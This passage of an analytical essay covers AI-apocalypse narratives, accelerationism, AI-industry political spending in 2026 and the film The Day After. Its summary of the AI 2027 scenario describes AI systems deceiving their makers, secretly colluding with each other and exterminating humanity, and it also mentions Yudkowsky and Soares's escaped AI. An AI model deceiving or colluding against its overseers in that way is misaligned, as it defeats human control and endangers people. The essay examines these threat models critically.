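Utopian optimism means looking forward to the benefits of AI without giving enough weight to the risks. Kurzweil, for example, forecasts that machines will solve hunger and climate change by mid-century. Apocalyptic pessimism is the reverse. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people who want to build godlike machines will fight people who don't, and that billions will die. Kurzweil also comes close to fatalist passivity when he says that his growth curves continued undisturbed through wars and depressions,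 which leaves governments with little to do.

Exclusive messianism is the belief that a small group will save everyone. Hughes's own AI example was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. It planned to work out how to build a friendly superintelligence before somebody else built a dangerous one, which Hughes called magical thinking. The label fits Yudkowsky less well now, since he has abandoned that plan and asks governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including people who share his aims.

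Hughes's list mixes errors about what will happen (optimism and pessimism) with errors about what to do (passivity and messianism). An outsider can often spot passivity or messianism without knowing the future, because both ignore things that other people could do. But pessimism is an error only if the danger is smaller than the pessimist thinks, and finding that out takes evidence about machines that Hughes's scheme can't provide.

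### Three recent versions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research, each version helping to build the next. China steals one of the systems and narrows the company's lead. Late in 2027 the company's researchers find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down.

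The story has two endings. In the one where the committee presses on, the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other without their makers' knowledge. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes the story's account of what happens next. For a time, people enjoy cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Then, in mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because it needs the space, and sends drones after the survivors. In the other ending, the committee slows down, the company builds systems it can understand, and humanity prospers, though a handful of people hold enormous power.

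*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, allows only one ending, human extinction. They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue. It may pursue something its makers never intended, much as people, whom evolution shaped to seek energy-rich food, invented sweeteners with no calories. A machine far more intelligent than people, with goals of its own, would use the planet's matter and energy for those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about an escaped AI named Sable, but they say the real sequence of events would differ. They compare predicting the outcome to playing chess against a strong computer, where a person can predict the loss but not the moves.

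Peter Thiel, the technology investor, tells a Christian version in which the villain is someone who warns of catastrophe. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and newspapers obtained recordings. Christian tradition describes the Antichrist as a deceiver who rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel suggested that such a person would rise to power today by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters. He expects someone who wants to stop science, rather than the mad scientist people might have expected a few centuries ago, and he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. He accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could do terrible harm, but he is more afraid of the world government that frightened people might accept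 for protection.

These stories place the blame differently. In *AI 2027*, no human wants the massacre, which happens because each side fears that the other will get ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares blame ignorance, and think that any builder, however decent, would fail with present methods. Thiel's villain is a person, and he casts the people who warn about AI as the great deceivers. Other stories, as in Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, give that role to AI itself, and the danger is a machine that pretends to be good.

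They also differ on timing. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* reports that a note later added to *AI 2027* said 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky and Soares decline on principle to give a date, and Thiel gave none either.

*AI 2027* mainly invited readers to argue with it, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for far more: a treaty that bans further progress towards superintelligence, international monitoring of all large collections of AI chips, and governments willing to destroy a data centre that defies the ban. They ask ordinary readers to write to their representatives, march and vote. Thiel, who was once the main financial backer of Yudkowsky's institute, wants his listeners to distrust this sort of proposal. A treaty with worldwide powers of inspection,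 adopted out of fear, is close to his description of how the Antichrist would take over. His listeners would therefore see the treaty as the disaster, while Yudkowsky's readers would see it as the rescue.

### The charge that AI doom is a religion

Some critics simply use religious words as insults. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil in 2008 before hundreds of "true believers", and says that what he once found funny now scares him. Thelot instead argues that end-times stories pass through six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a period of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue from above, and utopia. Thelot matches each stage to AI. Imperfect bodies are the soiled world, mass unemployment is the suffering, misaligned superintelligence is the threat, and the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer. Thelot concludes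 that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

In the Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor argues from past predictions of catastrophe that failed. He dates the first popular belief that technology would end civilization to the years just after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. People later feared nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming, but civilization has survived. Landau-Taylor thinks each fear spreads in the same way. Intellectuals point out that something would destroy humanity if it went far enough, which is usually true. Some of them then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they carefully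 list. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the story but leave out the assumptions. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, without anyone announcing that the danger has passed.

Pinker had made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), complaining that after decades of alarm about overpopulation, pollution and nuclear war, people now had to worry about robots as well. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the AI industry has drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of the debate. He thinks critics should dispute this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

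Together, these writers' points make a better argument than any one of them makes alone. People have believed this plot for centuries, and it has been false so far, so something other than evidence must make it attractive. If the AI version has the same plot, people may believe it for the same reason, even if they are clever and well informed. Widespread worry among experts would then be poor evidence that they are right. Accepting this argument doesn't require claiming that AI is safe.

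### Why resemblance proves little

The usual reply is that an idea's origins have no bearing on whether it is true. Moynihan describes an earlier version of this dispute. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian prophecy with God removed, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg answered in 1964 that belief in progress grew because the prophecy had failed. As time passed and the world did not end, people gradually came to see history as their own work. But Christianity had taught them to ask where history was going, and they stretched the idea of progress to answer a question too big for it.

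The reply succeeds against Thelot, whose own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment. A real asteroid would produce the same plot. In February 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent, before better measurements all but ruled it out. If those measurements had instead shown that it would hit, there would have been a prophecy, a period of dread, a threat and, with luck, a rescue, and the danger would still have been real.

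A warning's resemblance to apocalyptic stories counts against it only if people tell false warnings in this form more often than true ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI warnings are correct. Suppose also that people would turn a real danger into an apocalyptic story 80 percent of the time, and an imaginary one 90 percent of the time. Learning that the AI story is apocalyptic should then lower the estimate from 10 percent to 9. To lower it much further, a critic would have to show that people seldom describe real dangers this way. The same argument would apply to optimists' forecasts, which end in a perfected world.

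The extinction story has no such ending, which weakens the comparison. Thelot's six stages combine the optimists' utopia with the pessimists' catastrophe, although few people expect both. Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, from extinction, which ends that order and leaves a universe where nothing matters to anyone. Torres (2017) adds that Christian and Muslim doctrine rules out extinction, since souls are immortal and the story ends in heaven and hell. In a 2009 survey by the policy researcher Bruce Tonn, Christians overwhelmingly rejected the idea that humans would die out. This doesn't settle the matter, because secular people could have inherited the mood of Christian prophecy without the doctrine. But the ending Yudkowsky and Soares describe, with no judgment and no survivors, is quite unlike the one expected at Münster.

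The reply is less successful against the argument about experts. If a story attracts people whether or not it is true, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true. Moynihan partly agrees. He thinks AI poses real risks, but that people who discuss them are prone to stretch sensible ideas to meet religious needs. Late medieval theologians imagined a God whose power was limited only by logic, and some descriptions of superintelligence are very similar. That similarity is a reason to look harder at the claim that such a machine could do anything, and at the hope that a well-behaved one would settle every human disagreement. The religious parallel helps identify reasoning that needs checking, but it can't establish whether that reasoning is sound.

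### Why false alarms prove less than they seem to

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if an event has not happened in *n* trials, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Landau-Taylor describes roughly eight popular alarms, which gives one in ten. Thelot mentions an online list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world, most of them religious, which gives about one in 200. The answer depends almost entirely on which past alarms resemble the present one, and the formula cannot determine that. The starting assumption is also hard to defend for something as extreme as the end of the world. Even so, eight false alarms are too few to show that the chance of a ninth being real is negligible.

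Several of the eight were not false alarms, because they depended on conditions that have not been met. Nuclear winter is a prediction about what would happen after a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor argues that the models behind it are poor, and he may be right, but the absence of a nuclear winter does not show this. Nobody has built the cobalt bombs that were supposed to poison the whole Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is also conditional, as the "if" at the start of their book's title indicates, and its condition has not yet been met.

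Other dangers shrank because people acted. Landau-Taylor points to clean rivers and the replacement of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as proof that industry could solve the problems it caused. He also notes that most wealthy countries made the pollution controls compulsory. Governments might not have done so without the alarm. The same uncertainty surrounds the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Few computers failed, but programmers had spent years repairing them.

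A more philosophical reply is that nobody would be alive to record a true alarm. Suppose humanity has faced ten dangers, each with the same chance of killing everyone. If that chance was 1 percent, humanity would survive all ten about 90 percent of the time. If it was 50 percent, humanity would survive about once in a thousand times. Survival therefore seems to be strong evidence that the dangers were small, but people who look back will always find that they survived, whatever the odds were. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about how much it weakens the evidence. Some compare humanity to a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he is still entitled to suspect that they missed on purpose.

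The dispute hardly matters for most of the alarms on Landau-Taylor's list, because few of the popular alarms predicted total extinction. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. If he had been right, billions would have survived to confirm it. People would also have survived to see flooded cities and exhausted mines. The missing-witness reply applies only to forecasts of total extinction, so it is no excuse for forecasters who were wrong about smaller, checkable events.

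### What the old alarms show about forecasters

We can learn more about forecasters than about machines from past alarms. The interwar writers correctly predicted that aircraft would bomb cities but were wrong about the result. By Palladium's estimate, the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War, and bullets and shells caused most of the deaths. So a forecaster can understand a new weapon well and still misjudge how much damage a society can absorb. Similarly, someone who correctly predicts that AI systems will deceive their makers may still be wrong that this leads to extinction.

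Landau-Taylor's best criticism is of the step from saying a disaster is possible to saying it will come soon. He says elaborate models tend to hide this step, because readers see a graph and assume the numbers have some connection with the date of the disaster. He is equally skeptical of surveys of AI researchers, such as the one with the 5 percent median, because combining guesses about an unprecedented event need not produce knowledge. That seems fair, but it applies to reassuring guesses too. His own remark that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilization is such a guess, and he gives little evidence for it.

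Detail can also mislead readers, because each addition makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen as written. A scenario with ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before, has only a 35 percent chance of happening in full. *AI 2027* addresses this by explaining its dates in a footnote, which many readers missed.

But a detailed story with dates can also be publicly proved wrong. If AI systems are not doing most of the research at leading companies by the scenario's date, readers can hold that against its authors. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, which avoids false precision but means that a year without disaster doesn't count against their prediction. Thiel's version is even harder to check. Almost anyone who proposes a global safety rule could be the tyrant he warns about, and if no tyrant appears, he can say that the warning worked.

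## Effective accelerationism, from online manifesto to Washington

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose members want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. It began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in a post. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the post and some of the baffled replies. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

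The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. In a conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us (2023), Verdon said that the founders met in Twitter's audio chat rooms and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety advocates, whom they saw as hall monitors.

### The argument from physics

In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the latter also a pseudonym, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with the origin of life. Energy flowing through matter, such as sunlight falling on a chemical soup, can push the matter into arrangements that capture more energy and turn it into waste heat. They say the universe favours futures with more of these arrangements. Living things capture energy well and spread by copying themselves. Intelligence helps them find more resources,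 so it is part of the same process, as are companies and states. Because markets direct resources to the organisations that use them best, Jezos and bayeslord see capitalism as a form of intelligence, a view they credit to Land.

They conclude that governments should not obstruct the process. They argue that regulators know too little about a chaotic economy to control it, and that their rules reduce variety. To support the point about variety, they cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They want to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations. They have no particular loyalty to biological life, and Verdon expects intelligence to move into machines to reach the stars.

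The physics comes from Jeremy England, who developed the idea of dissipative adaptation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 2010s. He built on work from the 1990s by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks on how likely a process is to run backwards. In its simplest form, the chance of a sequence of molecular steps, divided by the chance of the same steps in reverse, is

e^(Q/kT),

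where Q is the heat released, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the steps release heat equal to 10 kT, they are e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as their reverse. Matter that an outside source keeps pushing can therefore get stuck in arrangements that it released a lot of heat to reach. England suggested that this could help explain how lifelike structures form.

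The formula only compares a process with its own reverse, and doesn't rank every possible future by the heat it would release. A singer who holds the right note can make a wine glass absorb sound until it shatters. The glass won't reassemble itself, but the fragments no longer resonate with the note, so they absorb less energy than the intact glass did.

Even if the tendency were as general as Jezos and bayeslord think, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help it along. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that statements about what is never imply, on their own, what ought to be. A reader who commented under the essay imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor could be right about what the universe wills and still be wrong to withhold treatment. Some supporters of e/acc reply that fighting the universe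 is pointless. This reply has the same problem as Land's politics, since an unstoppable process doesn't need a movement to protect it. If regulators can stop the process, people still have to decide whether they should.

The appeal to variety works only if each failure is contained. If a hundred firms try a hundred designs and ninety go bankrupt, the other ten can carry on with what worked, but if one design kills everyone, no firms are left to learn from it. Jezos and bayeslord can partly avoid this objection because they would accept machines as humanity's successors, but anyone who cares about human beings in particular needs another argument for speed. The two also claim that "zombie" machines without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones, but they give no evidence that consciousness is a competitive advantage.

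### Andreessen's manifesto and Buterin's d/acc

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, claims in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited. He names Jezos and bayeslord among his patron saints and borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", but unlike Land he writes that the machine "works for us".

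Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest, and concludes that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. But Nordhaus was estimating only who receives the gains from new technology. If a new factory process also poisoned a river, his figure would not include the damage.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of this enthusiasm but wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He proposed d/acc in November 2023 and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). The "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. Buterin wants faster progress on technologies that help people protect themselves, provided they don't give one authority control over everyone else. He imagines a new virus in 2042. Sewage monitoring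 has already stopped two earlier outbreaks, and this time cheap pocket devices test the air for it. About 60 percent of people wear masks when the devices beep and stay at home when they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months.

Developers can't always speed up defence alone, since an AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Buterin gives more weight to the objection that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before the defences are ready. His first answer is legal liability for people who use, offer or build harmful AI, and possibly for the owners of any equipment that a rogue AI takes over. If stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international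 bodies, and the approval would cover all the chips or none, so that nobody could single out a company or country.

This is far more drastic than most AI safety laws. It is also hard to reconcile with decentralization, because any one of the three bodies could halt the industry. In April 2026, Buterin and Verdon were still arguing over whether anyone can or should steer AI, in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z.

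### The cost of delay

Andreessen argues in his manifesto that slowing AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) responded by asking about the lives that AI could, just as theoretically, end. A simple calculation can count both the deaths AI might prevent and those it might cause.

Suppose AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. Suppose also that the delay makes it less likely that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. The two effects balance when the probability falls by

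6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

If a year of extra safety work cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, it would save 8 million lives on average, more than would be lost because of the delay. A cut to only 4.95 percent would save 4 million, fewer than would be lost.

Different assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| Assumption | Fall in risk needed to justify one year's delay |
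|---|---|
| AI prevents 6 million deaths a year; extinction kills 8 billion | 0.075 points |
| AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year | 0.75 points |
| The delay holds back only a tenth of the 6 million | 0.0075 points |
| A prevented death adds 10 years of life; a death by extinction costs 40 | 0.019 points |
| Extinction also prevents 800 billion future lives | 0.0007 points |

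The third row matters because few people want to slow medical AI itself. A pause on only the largest general systems would leave many existing tools in use, though it might also delay the systems that would make the biggest discoveries. The last row depends on whether people who don't exist yet count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks a utilitarian must count them, calculated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

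All five rows are based on the assumption that delay lowers the risk, which accelerationists have reasons to doubt. A less careful developer might catch up during the pause, or safety researchers might need more powerful systems to study. Suppose a year's delay has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction is only 0.02 points, too little to justify the delay in the first row. If delay raises the risk on average, counting future generations weakens the case for delay further. The case also depends on how large the risk is. On the first row's assumptions, someone who puts it at 0.05 percent couldn't justify a year's delay even if that eliminated the risk, while someone who puts it at 5 percent could justify the delay if it removed about 1/67 of the risk.

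The calculation shows that the two sides need to argue about how a year's delay would change the risk, which nobody has measured. It also makes the word "murder" look reckless, because by Andreessen's standard, releasing a system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would amount to 80 million murders on average.

### The catastrophes that accelerationists fear

Accelerationists often accuse their opponents of spreading doom, but they also predict disasters. Andreessen compares societies to sharks, which must "grow or die", and says that stagnation leads to internal fighting, collapse and death. He also predicts that democracies with weak technology will lose to their autocratic rivals. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names that include existential risk and tech ethics. Jezos and bayeslord warn that central control would fail even with Chinese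 Communist-style total surveillance.

Some of these predictions are more modest and easier to check. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that David Sacks, a technology investor who advised President Donald Trump on AI, warned in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Recessions are normal economic events, and heavy dependence on AI spending makes this one plausible. Andreessen's claim that societies must grow or die is much harder to test, since many societies have gone centuries with hardly any growth.

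Joe Lonsdale, an investor who has had Verdon on his podcast, argues that societies tend to work towards the stories they tell about themselves. He blames dystopian science fiction for souring people on technology and calls e/acc "the antidote". His argument is a hopeful version of the Warwick group's hyperstition, since he wants the stories to bring about a renaissance in the West.

### Race and inevitability

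In politics, the most common of these stories is the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that officials and AI companies use it to present regulation as a handicap the country can't accept. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style rules would burden American developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critics of this framing, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, who accused China hawks of manufacturing the arms race.

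People often combine the race argument with a claim that advanced AI is inevitable, but the two are in tension. If America can lose the race, the outcome isn't fixed, and government policy matters a great deal. The race argument challenges the response efficacy of a national law, meaning the belief that it would work. If China will build the dangerous system anyway, an American ban achieves little, but a treaty that binds both countries could still help. If advanced AI is inevitable, a treaty can't prevent it either. One would therefore expect talk of a race to reduce support for national rules more than for international ones, and talk of inevitability to reduce support for both.

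The evidence on whether either framing has these effects is thin. A randomised survey experiment could test this by adding a passage on China, or a claim that nobody can stop AI, to the description of an AI law that some participants read. No such result is firm enough to settle the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to support regulating it, but this correlation doesn't show how a message about China would change either attitude.

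A 2025 Gallup poll found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Most people accept the trade-off in the abstract, but they might answer differently if the question said that China would develop the technology first.

### Accelerationists and officials who favour speed

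In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Sacks was one of its three named authors. The plan called for federal agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, speed up permits for data centres, and take a state's AI laws into account when awarding AI funding. It also called for research into how AI systems work and for tests of their national security risks.

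An accelerationist could welcome much of this, but it isn't an e/acc programme. The plan relied on federal money, diplomacy and chip export controls, and aimed at American dominance. Jezos and bayeslord distrust central direction and don't insist that the future be American or even human.

Verdon and bayeslord founded the movement, and Andreessen joined it by adding "e/acc" to his online profile. Lonsdale promotes it. Sacks and Cruz have argued for faster development and lighter rules, but people can also favour these out of patriotism, a desire for profit or a dislike of bureaucracy. It is hard to tell how much e/acc changed policy. Some investors took a vocabulary and a sense of mission from it, but AI companies had financial reasons to oppose costly rules before Verdon began writing.

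### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Andreessen's manifesto lists it among his enemies, and in another 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he applied the charge to AI safety. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported from conviction and bootleggers supported for profit. On this view, people who sincerely fear AI lend credibility to executives who want protection from competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic, the AI company that has lobbied most visibly for safety laws, of pursuing regulatory capture.

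Safety laws can burden small companies more than large ones. If a law costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.05 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million loses a quarter. The start-up may give up or sell itself to the larger company.

Supporters of safety laws answer that a law can exempt small developers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin disagreed that it threatened open-source AI, because even Meta's large open model Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold. But he thought the threshold would become less useful over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for about $6 million, so a law based on cost either misses capable models or has to cover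 smaller companies.

The donations also complicate the charge. The president of OpenAI and one of the industry's largest investors have paid to fight strict rules, and Meta set up its own political group partly to counter state laws. If strict rules plainly protected big companies, these donors would be working against their own interests. Anthropic could still gain more than its rivals, because it has already invested in safety work that a law would require of everyone.

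Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) criticises both camps. It reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, and argues that all of them are trying to buy favourable policy. But a rule can be useful even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. Requiring tests for dangerous abilities, for example, might benefit Anthropic and also prevent a disaster.

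### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can accept donations of any size if it spends the money independently of candidates. Leading the Future, the first big super PAC devoted to AI, began in August 2025. It wants a single, light federal law to replace state AI rules. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $125 million of its funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) names Lonsdale as another main funder. Leading the Future pays for advertisements through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission.

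Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, also opposed candidates backed by the industry.

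Neither network talked much about AI to voters. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention it. Leading the Future paid for advertisements that praised one candidate in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did the same. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, in December 2025, referred to beating China and to "American technology investment" but never mentioned AI. The results are therefore a poor test of whether voters accept either side's story.

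The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. He wasn't the frontrunner when the attacks began, and Weigel thought the attacks helped him by making him better known. According to Fortune (2026), Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and pro-safety groups spent $19 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had no major support from AI companies and promised not to take direction from either side. Because more AI money was spent for Bores than against him, his defeat doesn't show that money decided the race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warns against reading the result as a simple victory for the industry.

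The networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculates that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. By the first days after the November election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave these totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
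| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 percent, with two of its candidates' races still undecided, against 59 percent for Public First. This lead is less impressive because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of its other eight races would have the same record. Public First's successes included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written state AI laws and won seats in the House of Representatives.

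Leading the Future's worst result was in South Carolina, where Republican Senator Darline Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and an allied committee had spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Democrats did well across the country that night, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, so her defeat is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

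The network also had trouble with a donor and with candidates it had backed. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Byron Donalds, whose successful campaign for governor of Florida received over $2 million in support from the super PAC, came out in favour of state AI rules that the super PAC's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah candidate whom the network's advertisement had praised for fighting Trump's movement, won and called for federal guardrails.

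Money may do more to block laws than to pass them. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop a bill. But the national law that Leading the Future wants would need 60 votes too.

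## The television film The Day After and American opinion on nuclear war

The television film *The Day After* offers a better test of how a story of catastrophe affects voters than the 2026 elections did. The American network ABC broadcast the film, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on Sunday, 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, which made it the most-watched television film up to then. Publicity began weeks in advance, so researchers had time to question people before the film as well as after it.

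### The film and the predictions about it

The first part of the film follows a surgeon, some airmen and a farming family preparing for a wedding, while a crisis in Germany worsens in the background. Then the missiles hit, and many of those who survive the blast die of radiation sickness. Farmers scoff when the government asks them to scrape away the contaminated topsoil and start planting again. No character takes a position on nuclear weapons. The Defense Department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, so the filmmakers did without its help. They also cut a reference to the Pershing II, a missile the United States was about to deploy in West Germany.

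The Pershing deployment was one of several reasons for alarm that year. In March President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on 1 September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze wanted both countries to stop adding to their arsenals. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982. In some polls 8 in 10 Americans supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviets would honour one. But Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, found that Americans' expectation of a nuclear war had already peaked in 1982.

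Both sides expected the film to have a large effect. Freeze groups got hold of advance copies and organised viewing parties to recruit members, and one activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". David Gergen, the White House communications director, thought the film would leave many people feeling hopeless.

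### What changed after the broadcast

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the film. According to *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), its clearest effect was that people thought about nuclear war more, but this faded after several weeks.

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on people's minds the second time. They rated their chances of surviving one lower, and fewer of them wanted to survive. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

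That combination is hard to reconcile with Witte's model of fear and efficacy, in which frightened people who doubt they can help should turn away from the subject. One possible explanation is that stating an intention takes no effort. Another is that efficacy didn't fall, since Fiske lists it among the things the film left unchanged.

Most of these changes appeared among both viewers and non-viewers, so the weeks of argument about the film must have had some effect of their own. A 1985 study by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, described by Fiske, found that people thought about nuclear war more if they had watched the film, read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. After the broadcast, people were gloomier about whether there would be enough shelters, food and medical care, and whether the country could rebuild. Worry increased most among less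 educated viewers.

Still, watching the film seems to have had some effect of its own. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and ten days after it, without telling them why. Only the students who had watched the film became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects.

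### Why opinions on policy stayed the same

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey from the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. The survey found no change in support for a mutual nuclear freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament or the perceived likelihood of war. The short gap between the two sets of interviews rules out most outside events as an influence. But the people interviewed before the film had already been exposed to weeks of publicity, and those interviewed after it had had no time to think it over. With samples of this size, the survey could also have missed a shift of up to about 5 percentage points in support for a freeze.

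Fiske cites more than a dozen reports on *The Day After*, and none found an effect on policy preferences. Their samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and their follow-ups from minutes to months later. Support for a nuclear freeze was already so high that it had little room to rise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because attitudes to defence spending didn't change either.

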